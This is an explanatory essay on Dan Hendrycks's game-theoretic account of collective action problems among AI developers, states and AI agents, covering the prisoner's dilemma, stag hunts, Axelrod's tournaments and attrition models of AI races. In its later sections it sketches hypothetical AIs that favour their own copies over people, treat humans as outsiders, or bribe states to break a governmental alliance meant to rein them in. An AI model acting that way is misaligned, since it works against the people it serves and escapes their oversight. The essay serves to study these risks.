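# Dan Hendrycks on game theory, cooperation and conflict among AI developers, states and AI agents

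## What is Hendrycks's argument, and which games does it rest on?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. He created MMLU, a widely used test of what language models know, and he advises Elon Musk's company xAI on safety for a salary of one dollar.

Much of Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (CRC Press, 2025) concerns whether people can understand a single AI system, rely on it and keep it to their purposes. Chapter 7, "Collective Action Problems", covers a danger that would remain even if they could. Hendrycks argues that steering each agent is not the same as steering the system they form, because companies, states or AI agents may each act rationally and still produce a result that none of them wants. The general idea comes from the economist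 Thomas Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, and the mathematics comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Hendrycks's contribution is to apply them to AI.

One of Hendrycks's examples is the Rockefeller forest in northern California, where the trees average more than 350 feet tall. Height helps a tree only by keeping its neighbours from shading its leaves, and it takes resources and makes the trunk more likely to fail. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light while using far fewer resources and facing less risk of trunk failure. But nothing can enforce such a limit, and if only one tree stopped growing, it would end up in the shade. Hendrycks sees the same pattern in long working hours and military budgets. Agents compete for something scarce, each can get more of it by giving up something else it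 values, and those who hold back lose out to those who don't. The survivors end up with no more of the scarce thing than the group had at the start, and they have lost what they gave up.

Hendrycks divides the dangers into two sets, though he acknowledges that the division is crude. Multi-human dynamics arise among the companies and states that build and adopt AI. They include AI races, in which competition pushes each competitor to move faster and less carefully than all would prefer. Multi-AI dynamics arise among AI agents as people give them more autonomy. Here he worries about selfish behaviour, harmful forms of cooperation, threats and war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also treats systems of many agents as a distinct safety problem.

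### Two prisoners

The simplest model behind all this is the prisoner's dilemma. Police have caught Alice and Bob breaking into a house and hold them in separate cells. They can prove trespass but need a confession to prove that the pair planned a burglary. Each suspect may cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing. In Hendrycks's version the payoffs are years in jail, written as negative numbers, with Alice's first:

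| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **Alice confesses** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Suppose Alice cares only about her own sentence. If Bob stays silent, confessing lets her walk free instead of serving one year. If Bob confesses, confessing means she serves three years instead of eight. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, the choice that is best for her whatever Bob does. Because the table is symmetric, confessing is his dominant strategy too.

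So both confess and both serve three years. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Alice alone switched to silence, she would serve eight years instead of three. The outcome is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual silence would spare each of them two years. The two properties are independent, so an outcome can be stable even though it is bad for everyone in it, and the chapter's whole argument depends on this.

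These ideas predate Hendrycks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the game theorist Howard Raiffa as saying that economists "probably knew for a long time before 1950" that dominant strategies could lead to inefficient results. The model counts only the players' interests and leaves out those of others, such as the police, who would welcome two confessions. Hendrycks makes the same point about two shopkeepers whose price war is a dilemma for them but saves their customers money.

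### What a penalty changes

If the payoffs cause the trouble, one remedy is to change them. Hendrycks borrows his illustration from organised crime, where gangs punish members who talk to the police. He adds the equivalent of three years in jail to the cost of confessing, whatever the partner does:

| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | −1, −1 | −8, −3 |
| **Alice confesses** | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

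If Bob stays silent, Alice now does better to stay silent too, because she serves one year instead of three. If he confesses, she still does better to confess, because she serves six years instead of eight. She no longer has a dominant strategy. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. It has two equilibria, mutual silence and mutual confession, and mutual confession is now worse for both players than it was before the penalty.

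Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, Alice should stay silent only if she thinks Bob is at least 50% likely to do the same. A penalty between one and five years produces a stag hunt. Below one year, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above five years, silence becomes the dominant strategy, so neither needs to trust the other. Hendrycks compares the penalty to regulation that makes risky strategies less profitable for AI companies. Going by his table, a moderate rule would make cooperation possible but not certain, and each company would still need some reason to believe that the others will comply.

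His other remedy is to make the players more altruistic. Hendrycks expects that agents who gave their partner's sentence the same weight as their own would converge on silence, but his jail terms support this only in part. Such agents want to minimize the total sentence, which is two years if both stay silent, eight if only one does and six if both confess. A perfect altruist who is sure that the partner will confess should therefore confess too, so mutual confession remains an equilibrium. The result is another stag hunt, though an easier one, since silence now makes sense if the partner is at least 25% likely to stay silent.

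This matters for one of the chapter's strongest claims, that agents may fail together even when all of them, human and AI, share the same goals. The stag hunt supports that claim, because two players who want exactly the same thing can still get stuck in the worse equilibrium if neither trusts the other to move. The prisoner's dilemma does not support it, because Alice and Bob each want their own freedom and so do not share a goal. The stag hunt is a milder problem than the dilemma, since communication and a little confidence may be enough to solve it.

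### Playing again

Real agents usually meet more than once. When the same two play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's last move. If Alice confesses in one round, Bob can punish her by confessing in the next, which leaves her worse off than if he had stayed silent, whatever she does in that round. If she goes back to staying silent, he can reward her by staying silent too.

If both players know which round is the last, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the final one, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. Perfectly rational players therefore never cooperate, even over a hundred rounds. People do not seem to play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes informal experiments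 that Raiffa ran around 1951, in which neither the subjects he had tutored nor the others followed the argument.

If the players do not know when the game will end, the argument has no known last round to start from. Suppose one player stays silent until the partner confesses, then confesses in every later round. Hendrycks calls this strategy grudger, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod calls it permanent retaliation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Against a grudger, a player who always stays silent serves one year in every round, an expected total of 1/(1 − *w*) years. A player who always confesses serves no time in the first round and three years in every later round, an expected total of 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Silence is at least as good when 1 ≤ 3*w*, or when *w* is at least 1/3. If *w* is 90%, the player can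 expect to serve ten years by staying silent and 27 by confessing.

Hendrycks says that AI agents that meet repeatedly may cooperate if they are unsure enough whether their dealings are about to end. Strictly, they need a high enough chance that the dealings will continue. At *w* = 1/5, the players are quite unsure about the future but should still confess. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It rises to 1/2 under the payoffs that Axelrod used (5 points for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone cooperator).

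Even above the threshold, repetition does not guarantee cooperation. If one player always defects, the other can do no better than always defect too, so permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at any value of *w*. Axelrod also proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every partner.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Since no strategy is best in theory, Axelrod tested which ones do well in practice. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated game and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries, and it won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the result and invited new entries. He received 62, from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again.

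It did so without ever outscoring a partner, because a tit-for-tat player defects only in reply to a defection and so never defects more often than the other side. It succeeds by drawing at a high score. Under Hendrycks's jail terms, two tit-for-tat players serve six years each over six rounds, while two players who always defect serve 18 each. When the two types meet, the defector serves 15 years and the tit-for-tat player 23, so the defector wins the match but serves far longer than either member of the cooperating pair.

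Hendrycks stresses that the ranking therefore depends on who else is playing. In the six-round example, tit-for-tat comes out ahead on average only if more than about 36% of a player's partners use it. In matches of 200 rounds, a little over 1% is enough, because the first-round loss is small compared with the gains from later rounds. Longer relationships make it much easier for a small group of cooperators to get started.

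The tournaments happened to suit tit-for-tat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving original code to run on modern machines and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns and a more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might well have had another winner with different random numbers. The high rate of cooperation also helped tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

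Knight and colleagues then added a 1% chance that any move would come out as its opposite. Tit-for-tat lost its lead, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished above it. When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single slip sets off a string of retaliations that neither can stop. In a larger, error-free tournament of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by machine, and no program from the original tournament finished higher than sixteenth. Reciprocity is still a sound principle, but tit-for-tat can't be recommended as a general strategy. This fits Hendrycks's own warning that it is a misconception to believe nice and forgiving strategies always win.

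### Many players

Punishing a defector is fairly simple when there is only one partner to punish. In a large group it is much harder, because a player who stops cooperating hurts the innocent along with the guilty. Hendrycks models such collective action problems, in which each player gains by leaving the cost of a shared benefit to others and all lose if most do so, with a small table. Contributing costs a player *c*, and *b* is the player's share of the benefit when the rest of the group contributes. The entries are your payoffs:

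| | The rest contribute | The rest free ride |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **You free ride** | *b* | 0 |

Free riding is better by *c* in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. If everyone free rides, each gets 0, although each could have had *b* − *c*. As long as *b* is larger than *c*, this is the prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale.

The table assumes, as Hendrycks states, that one player's contribution is so small that withholding it barely changes the total. The benefit *b* is therefore the same whether or not a player contributes. Suppose instead that each of *n* contributions adds *b*/*n* to everybody's benefit. A player who drops out then saves *c* and loses *b*/*n*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, a player gains by free riding in a group of 100, where the loss is 0.1, but not in a group of four, where it is 2.5. The assumption is natural for two of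 Hendrycks's cases, voters and people deciding whether to follow health rules in a pandemic, but it needs more defence when the players are a handful of leading AI developers.

Penalties work more simply here than they did for Alice and Bob, because the temptation not to contribute is the same size in both columns. Any penalty above *c* makes contributing dominant, and nobody has to trust anybody. Hendrycks distinguishes mutual coercion, through social norms and reputation, from external coercion, through laws and sanctions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people who ignored the rules risked their neighbours' disapproval, which is mutual coercion, and some places required proof of vaccination for entry, which is external coercion. The main difficulty is finding someone with the power to impose the penalty.

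Hendrycks doubts that more capable decision-makers would solve the problem of common pool resources, such as a fishery or a rainforest, which users exhaust because each gains by taking more than a sustainable share. If AI representatives managed the resource, they would "inherit the same incentive structure", so the problem would probably remain. The games support this view, because the payoffs in the table don't depend on how clever the players are. Users who deplete a fishery may understand what they are doing. But the games also assume that players cannot bind themselves, and Axelrod lists the absence of enforceable commitments among his basic conditions. If AI representatives could commit their owners to a quota and prove that the owners were keeping to it, the game and its incentives would be different.

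## Why would companies and states race if they see the danger?

Hendrycks argues that holding back helps only if others hold back too. A company or state may see that rushing is dangerous and still choose to rush rather than let a less careful rival get ahead. He gives the example of the first chatbots built on large language models. Some companies delayed theirs for fear of spreading misinformation, while others released early and won attention and investment. The cautious companies then rushed out their own. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the early releasers had switched from cooperating to defecting.

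### An auction of risk

Hendrycks models the race between companies as a contest of attrition, an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1974 work on fights between animals. It works like an auction in which each company bids the chance of catastrophe it will tolerate, instead of money. The highest bidder wins the whole prize if no catastrophe happens, but everyone bears the risk. Hendrycks compares the contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

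Hendrycks estimates that two rivals who understand the state of the competition equally well would run a 33% risk of an outcome as bad as winning would be good. He adds that market pressure may make companies value winning almost as highly as survival. They might then accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

The figure comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022), who took it from a 2007 textbook, *Algorithmic Game Theory*. Dafoe reports that in a typical two-player auction of this kind, each player can expect to pay a third of what the prize is worth to them on average. He interprets this as a limit on the risk a leader should accept, so a leader who thought the prize as good as nuclear war is bad should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

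The auction result does not quite show that. The standard calculation, set out in Wikipedia's *All-pay auction*, assumes that each player has a private value for the prize, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A player with value *v* then bids *v*²/2. These bids average 1/6, which is a third of the average value of 1/2. But that average includes players who value the prize little, and those who value it most bid half of what it is worth to them. The calculation also doesn't apply to rivals who know they value the prize equally. As *Comparing all-pay auctions under complete information* explains, such rivals have to bid at random, and there is no reason to expect the same revenue. If both know that the prize is worth *X*, each bids anything from 0 to *X* with equal probability, and the average bid is half the prize's value.

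Treating risk as an auction bid is also difficult because bidders pay separately, while two companies risking the same catastrophe share one risk. The model therefore needs a rule for whose bid sets that risk. Hendrycks treats the all-pay auction and the war of attrition as the same model, but Krishna and Morgan (1997) distinguish them. In an all-pay auction the winner pays their own bid, while in a war of attrition the winner pays only the second-highest bid.

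Suppose the winner's bid sets the risk of disaster for both companies, and *X* is both the value of winning and the loss from a disaster. A company that lets its rival win at risk *q* can expect −*qX*, because it loses the prize but still faces the risk. If it bids slightly more, it can expect about (1 − *q*)*X* − *qX*, which is better at any risk below 100%. Each company therefore has reason to keep outbidding the other past 33%, until disaster is certain.

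Now suppose the risk rises while both companies compete and stops rising when one quits, so the lower bid sets the risk. Quitting then also protects the company that quits. In one equilibrium, each company bids at random, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. Against such a rival, a company that bids *p* wins with probability *p*, at an average risk of *p*/2, and loses with probability 1 − *p*, at a risk of *p*. Its expected payoff is *p*(1 − *p*)*X* − (1 − *p*)*pX*, which is zero for every *p*, so it can't gain by changing its bid. The risk, set by the lower of the two bids, averages 33%.

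A simpler calculation gives the same number. If *p* is the overall chance of catastrophe and the companies are equally likely to win, each company's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*X*/2 − *pX*, which is zero when *p* = 1/3. This calculation alone gives the highest risk at which entering the race is worthwhile compared with a world in which nobody races. It doesn't determine the risk at which a company already in the race should stop.

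Hendrycks's 33% is therefore defensible as the average risk in one equilibrium of one version of the game. The risk can be higher, since in a quarter of such races both companies bid above 50%. A different equilibrium is also possible. If one company is sure that the other will never quit, it does best to quit at once, and the race ends with no risk.

The figure also holds only if the catastrophe is exactly as bad as the prize is good. If it is *k* times as bad, the break-even risk is 1/(1 + 2*k*), which is 20% when the catastrophe is twice as bad and about 5% when it is ten times as bad. Hendrycks expects races to follow one another, which makes these differences matter more. With a 33% risk per race, the chance of getting through three independent races is (2/3)³, or about 30%, compared with about 86% at a 5% risk per race.

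Hendrycks and Dafoe expect real competitors to do worse than rational ones. Newcomers often overbid in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay, and Dafoe repeats an economists' joke that the quick way to raise $100 is to auction off $10 this way. The companies that stay in a race may also be those that underestimate its dangers. Dafoe adds that each competitor may come to think it is more careful than its rivals, and take more risk in response to recklessness that it partly imagines.

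### States that arm out of fear

Hendrycks uses the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950, to explain why states race. Two peaceful nations watch each other's strength. One comes to believe the other has better weapons and builds up its own. The other sees this and responds, and both end up in more danger than before. Hendrycks's example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He expects the same fear to push armies to automate with AI, because a force that waits for human decisions may be too slow against one that doesn't.

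With more than two states, the race becomes a collective action problem, and Hendrycks calls one extreme outcome a flash war. Several nations let AI systems retaliate without human approval to defend themselves. One system mistakes something harmless for an attack and strikes back. The target's system retaliates, others join in, and the war escalates before people can stop it. Keeping soldiers involved may not help much if they just carry out what the AI recommends.

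Even very reliable automated retaliation systems could start a war by accident. Suppose five countries each have a system with a 1% chance per year of a false alarm that sets off a war. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the 63% depends entirely on it. The security dilemma explains why states might automate retaliation, but whether a false alarm would then spread depends on how they build their warning systems and how much authority they give them.

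Hendrycks's economic example is the autonomous economy, in which companies have delegated so much work and so many decisions to AI that people can no longer steer it. Keeping human workers counts as contributing, and automating counts as free riding. Each company gains by automating regardless of what the others do, and every round of automation makes it harder to turn back. It is reasonable to assume here that one player's choice barely affects the total, since no single firm's staffing determines whether people control the economy. Hendrycks's assumption that all the companies would prefer to avoid the outcome is less certain. Early rounds of automation may benefit both firms and customers, and the race harms them collectively only once people have lost enough control.

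### Which game is the AI race?

Hendrycks says that each nation does better to escalate whatever the others do, which makes the race between states a prisoner's dilemma. This is in tension with his description of two peaceful nations that each arm only because they fear the other. If each would prefer to stay unarmed as long as the other did, they are in a stag hunt, and reassurance could end the build-up. The games can be told apart by asking whether a competitor would still want to press ahead if it were certain its rival had stopped.

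An online post, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its opponent. A lone builder therefore gains 1 while the other country loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1, so each country does better to build whatever the other does. Once both have the weapons, however, mutually assured destruction means that a country that expects no attack does better not to launch one. Given a few assumptions, the decision whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt.

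Researchers have put the race between the United States and China in both categories. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest under certain conditions, which may or may not hold now.

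The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint, and in a stag hunt that is rational only when it trusts the other side. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. This fits the stag hunt reading, because neither state would need to check on the other if restraint were best whatever the other did. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says directly that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

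The game may also change as the technology advances. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop, which they can't reverse. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Progress by the leading firm also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise profits by 2% at a 1% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If it would raise profits by 1% at a 2% risk, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

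What happens next depends on how well the firms can observe and trust each other. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the two rates meet, because a firm that stops then knows its rival will have no reason to continue alone. If there is a delay in finding out, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop have a similar effect. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can do harm in that intermediate range, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

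Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In his model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both sides equally. Each player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race, but it widens the range of cases in which players deploy even though the expected result is negative. The same thing happened in the attrition model when the winner's bid set the risk.

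These two models differ on what stopping achieves. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so a player who stops gives up the prize and faces the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built and can lead a rival to stop too. Seeing the danger restrains a competitor only in the second model, where stopping makes the world safer.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues at the University of Chicago have studied how market structure affects the race. Fudenberg and Koh describe the Chicago model as static, meaning that developers choose how much safety to give up for speed but cannot watch and respond to one another. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's summary, *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*, the result supports Hendrycks's view of the effect of competition. But a static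 model cannot show whether developers would slow down if they saw others doing so.

### What might slow a race

Hendrycks's main remedy is again regulation that changes the payoffs. Tan would change them by making developers liable for the harm they cause to everyone, because each developer counts only its own share of the loss. Tan concedes that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that developers can't be sure in advance that a failure would go that far.

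Tan also proposes sharing the prize. In the version of attrition where the lower bid sets the risk, the average risk falls from 33% to about 17% if the winner keeps three quarters of *X* and gives the other side the rest. With an even split, neither side has any incentive to race.

Hendrycks's example of cooperation between developers is the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious developer that shared its values and came close to building AGI. In the attrition model, this is a promise to quit. But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, so no rival can rely on it. The clause has not kept OpenAI out of a race. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing each other "straight to self-improving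 superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Hendrycks suggests that states regulate their own AI companies strictly and visibly, because other governments may take this as a credible sign that a state would keep to an international standard. Such a signal could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a rival would only learn that it could safely defect. Other governments must also be able to check the signal. A July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China is meant to make this possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said that companies should disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as reported in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

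The attrition model leaves out inequality between rivals. A slowdown that freezes the current order hurts the follower much more than the leader. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also points to a competitor's position, and not just how close the race is, as a cause of risk-taking.

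Hendrycks suggests that competitors may race partly because they do not see the danger clearly or in the same way. Better shared knowledge of the risk would change the payoffs they perceive. In the attrition model where the lower bid sets the risk, this could help a great deal, because companies that came to see catastrophe as ten times worse would accept far less risk. In Tan's model it would not help at all. Knowledge is most useful when competitors also expect each other to act on it.

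### The race in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, they were describing a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

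In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Hendrycks's models would predict this, since a company that stops alone may lose the race without ending it. The decision doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a player in a stag hunt also defects when it expects others to.

By the summer, many people inside the companies wanted someone else to impose restraint. In July, more than 1,300 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, Axios reported. These appeals are good evidence that the leaders see the danger and dislike the outcome, but weaker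 evidence that they would stop if others did. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone, yet without one, each would keep racing even if the others stopped. It is also unclear whether China is the main obstacle. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that companies often blame China for the race, although they seem to put the most pressure on one another.

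Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as a strict prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If racing were the dominant strategy, a self-interested company would not hold back alone. But Anthropic may have given up little. Smaller-scale research continued, and in December forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A short delay may also improve a company's reputation or security. Hendrycks recommends signals of this kind, and this one will matter more if rivals respond with their own delays. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed joint restraint, with companies agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

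On 18 November, Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had taken a different approach by publishing a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. In Chapter 7's terms, this is mutual coercion, an attempt to make a company lose its reputation if it defects. But the chapter attributes racing to the position companies are in, which implies that a rival in Anthropic's place would behave in much the same way. Shaming one company changes the race only if the others expect the same treatment. Otherwise it may just help Anthropic's competitors, including xAI, which Hendrycks advises.

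## What could make AI agents cooperate, and could that harm people?

Hendrycks thinks more cooperative AI agents would be only part of the answer to the problems described so far, because it matters whom an agent cooperates with. For example, the two shopkeepers whose price war saves their customers money could cooperate by fixing prices, and their customers would pay more.

Hendrycks takes five mechanisms that lead animals and people to cooperate, and asks how each might work among AI agents and how it might backfire. Four of them come with a condition. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, where *b* is larger than *c*. Each agent does best to accept help and give none, so with nothing else in play this is a prisoner's dilemma. The mechanisms change that when their conditions hold:

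| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w*: chance that the same two agents meet again | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q*: chance that an agent knows another's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r*: how closely the two are related | *r* above 1/3 |
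| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: largest group size; *m*: number of groups | *n* below 2*m* |

The conditions come from the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak's 2006 paper "Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation", which Hendrycks recommends to his readers. Nowak's remaining mechanism is network reciprocity, in which clusters of cooperators do better than defectors, as *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* explains. Hendrycks replaces it with institutions, which have no such formula. This omission matters little for AI agents, because network reciprocity requires *b*/*c* to exceed the average number of neighbours an agent deals with. Here, that average would have to be below three, and AI agents can deal with thousands.

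Some mechanisms support cooperation more strongly than others, even when the conditions for each are met. Direct reciprocity can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each agent still has to trust the other to cooperate, according to *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. Kin selection and group selection make cooperation the dominant strategy, so no trust is needed. (This follows from Hendrycks's payoff tables after correcting a misprinted plus sign in the table for group selection.) Cooperation among closely related AIs could therefore be sturdier than cooperation between AIs and people, which would have to rest on reciprocity.

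### Favours and reputations

As with the grudger, direct reciprocity works only if the value of a lasting exchange of favours, (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), exceeds that of taking *b* once and getting nothing afterwards. Hendrycks expects direct reciprocity to work against people. A person may need several hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds, so the more capable AIs become, the less people have to offer them. If a person can return only 1.05 for a favour that costs 1, *w* must exceed about 0.95, which means the two must expect more than 21 meetings, compared with 1.5 when *b* is 3. If *b* falls below *c*, no number of meetings is enough. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares people's prospects to those of ravens, with whom humans rarely cooperate because ravens offer little in return.

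Hendrycks worries that AIs will have better partners than people, but the formula only compares helping a person with not helping. Better partners matter only if an AI must give up one exchange to make another. Suppose that an AI that helps a person must pass up an exchange with another AI that would bring a net gain of 2. The cost of helping then rises from 1 to 3, so the AI gains nothing even if the person returns 3. But an AI that can run many copies of itself may be able to deal with both partners, unless computing power is scarce. People could also remain valuable for what they control, such as electricity and legal permission, even if their work is slow.

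AIs might also offer favours to states. Hendrycks imagines that an autonomous AI causes a catastrophe and that governments agree to rein such systems in. Powerful AIs then promise rewards to any state that takes their side. Each state that accepts shifts the balance of power and gives the others more reason to accept, which makes this closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. The governments' alliance could hold if its members trusted one another from the start, but a few early defections might break it.

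In large groups, where the same two agents seldom meet twice, reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated encounters. Suppose agents refuse to help anyone they know to be selfish, and each knows its partner's record with probability *q*. If being helped is worth *b* and helping takes *c* from the helper, a selfish agent gets *b*(1 − *q*) on average, while a helpful agent among other helpful agents gets *b* − *c*. The helpful agent does better when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. AI agents could meet this condition by keeping scores on one another.

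Hendrycks warns that if agents depend on their reputations, anyone who can damage those reputations can extort them. A reputation for ruthlessness may also benefit an agent, because others give way to agents they fear. Raising *q* would not prevent this. The formula assumes that agents reward a record of helpfulness, but better information would also make a record of ruthlessness more widely known.

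### Copies and groups

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. If a relative gains three times what the helper loses, kin selection favours helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is 1/2, but not a first cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8. An exact copy of an AI would have a relatedness of 1, so kin selection would favour helping it whenever it gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks fears that AIs will share resources with their own copies and variants and neglect everyone else. He notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, so they would come last.

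The analogy with relatives is incomplete, because similarity alone gives an AI no reason to favour its copies. A gene for helping relatives spreads because the relatives who survive carry it too. But a company copies an AI model because the model is useful, whether or not its copies help one another. For an AI to favour its copies, its training or the way people choose which models to keep would have to reward doing so.

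Group selection works through competition between groups, as when an army of brave soldiers defeats an army of cowards even though bravery is dangerous for each soldier. If helping gives the recipient a benefit of *b* = 3 and the helper loses *c* = 1, group selection can favor cooperation among twenty groups of up to 39 members each. If the benefit is only 1.05, groups of ten would have to number more than 200. Hendrycks acknowledges that biologists dispute most of the proposed examples of group selection in nature.

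Hendrycks describes an economy in which AIs run most companies, and companies whose AIs work well together drive out the rest. The danger is that these AIs could be hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own group but can be vicious to others, and AIs may likewise treat other AIs as their group and people as outsiders. But while people still add value, competition between companies could just as well unite each company's people and AIs against its rivals. Hendrycks also makes the split depend on whether people add value, since he expects groups made up only of AIs to win unless humans contribute something.

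### A Leviathan for AIs

Institutions can make cooperation pay by punishing those who defect. Hendrycks illustrates this with the pacifist's dilemma, which he takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. The name Leviathan, for a power strong enough to keep the peace, goes back to Thomas Hobbes. These are the payoffs that Pinker (2011), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, gives, with yours first:

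| | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You are peaceful** | 5, 5 | −100, 10 |
| **You attack** | 10, −100 | −50, −50 |

Attacking is better against a pacifist (10 instead of 5) and against an aggressor (−50 instead of −100), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks's table has the same numbers except that mutual peace is worth 105, under the label "Peace + Profit". Attacking a pacifist then yields 10 instead of 105, which makes the game a stag hunt. Each side should stay peaceful if it thinks the other is at least 35% likely to do so. The extra 100 seems to belong to a different remedy of Pinker's, commerce, which gives both sides profits that they would lose by fighting.

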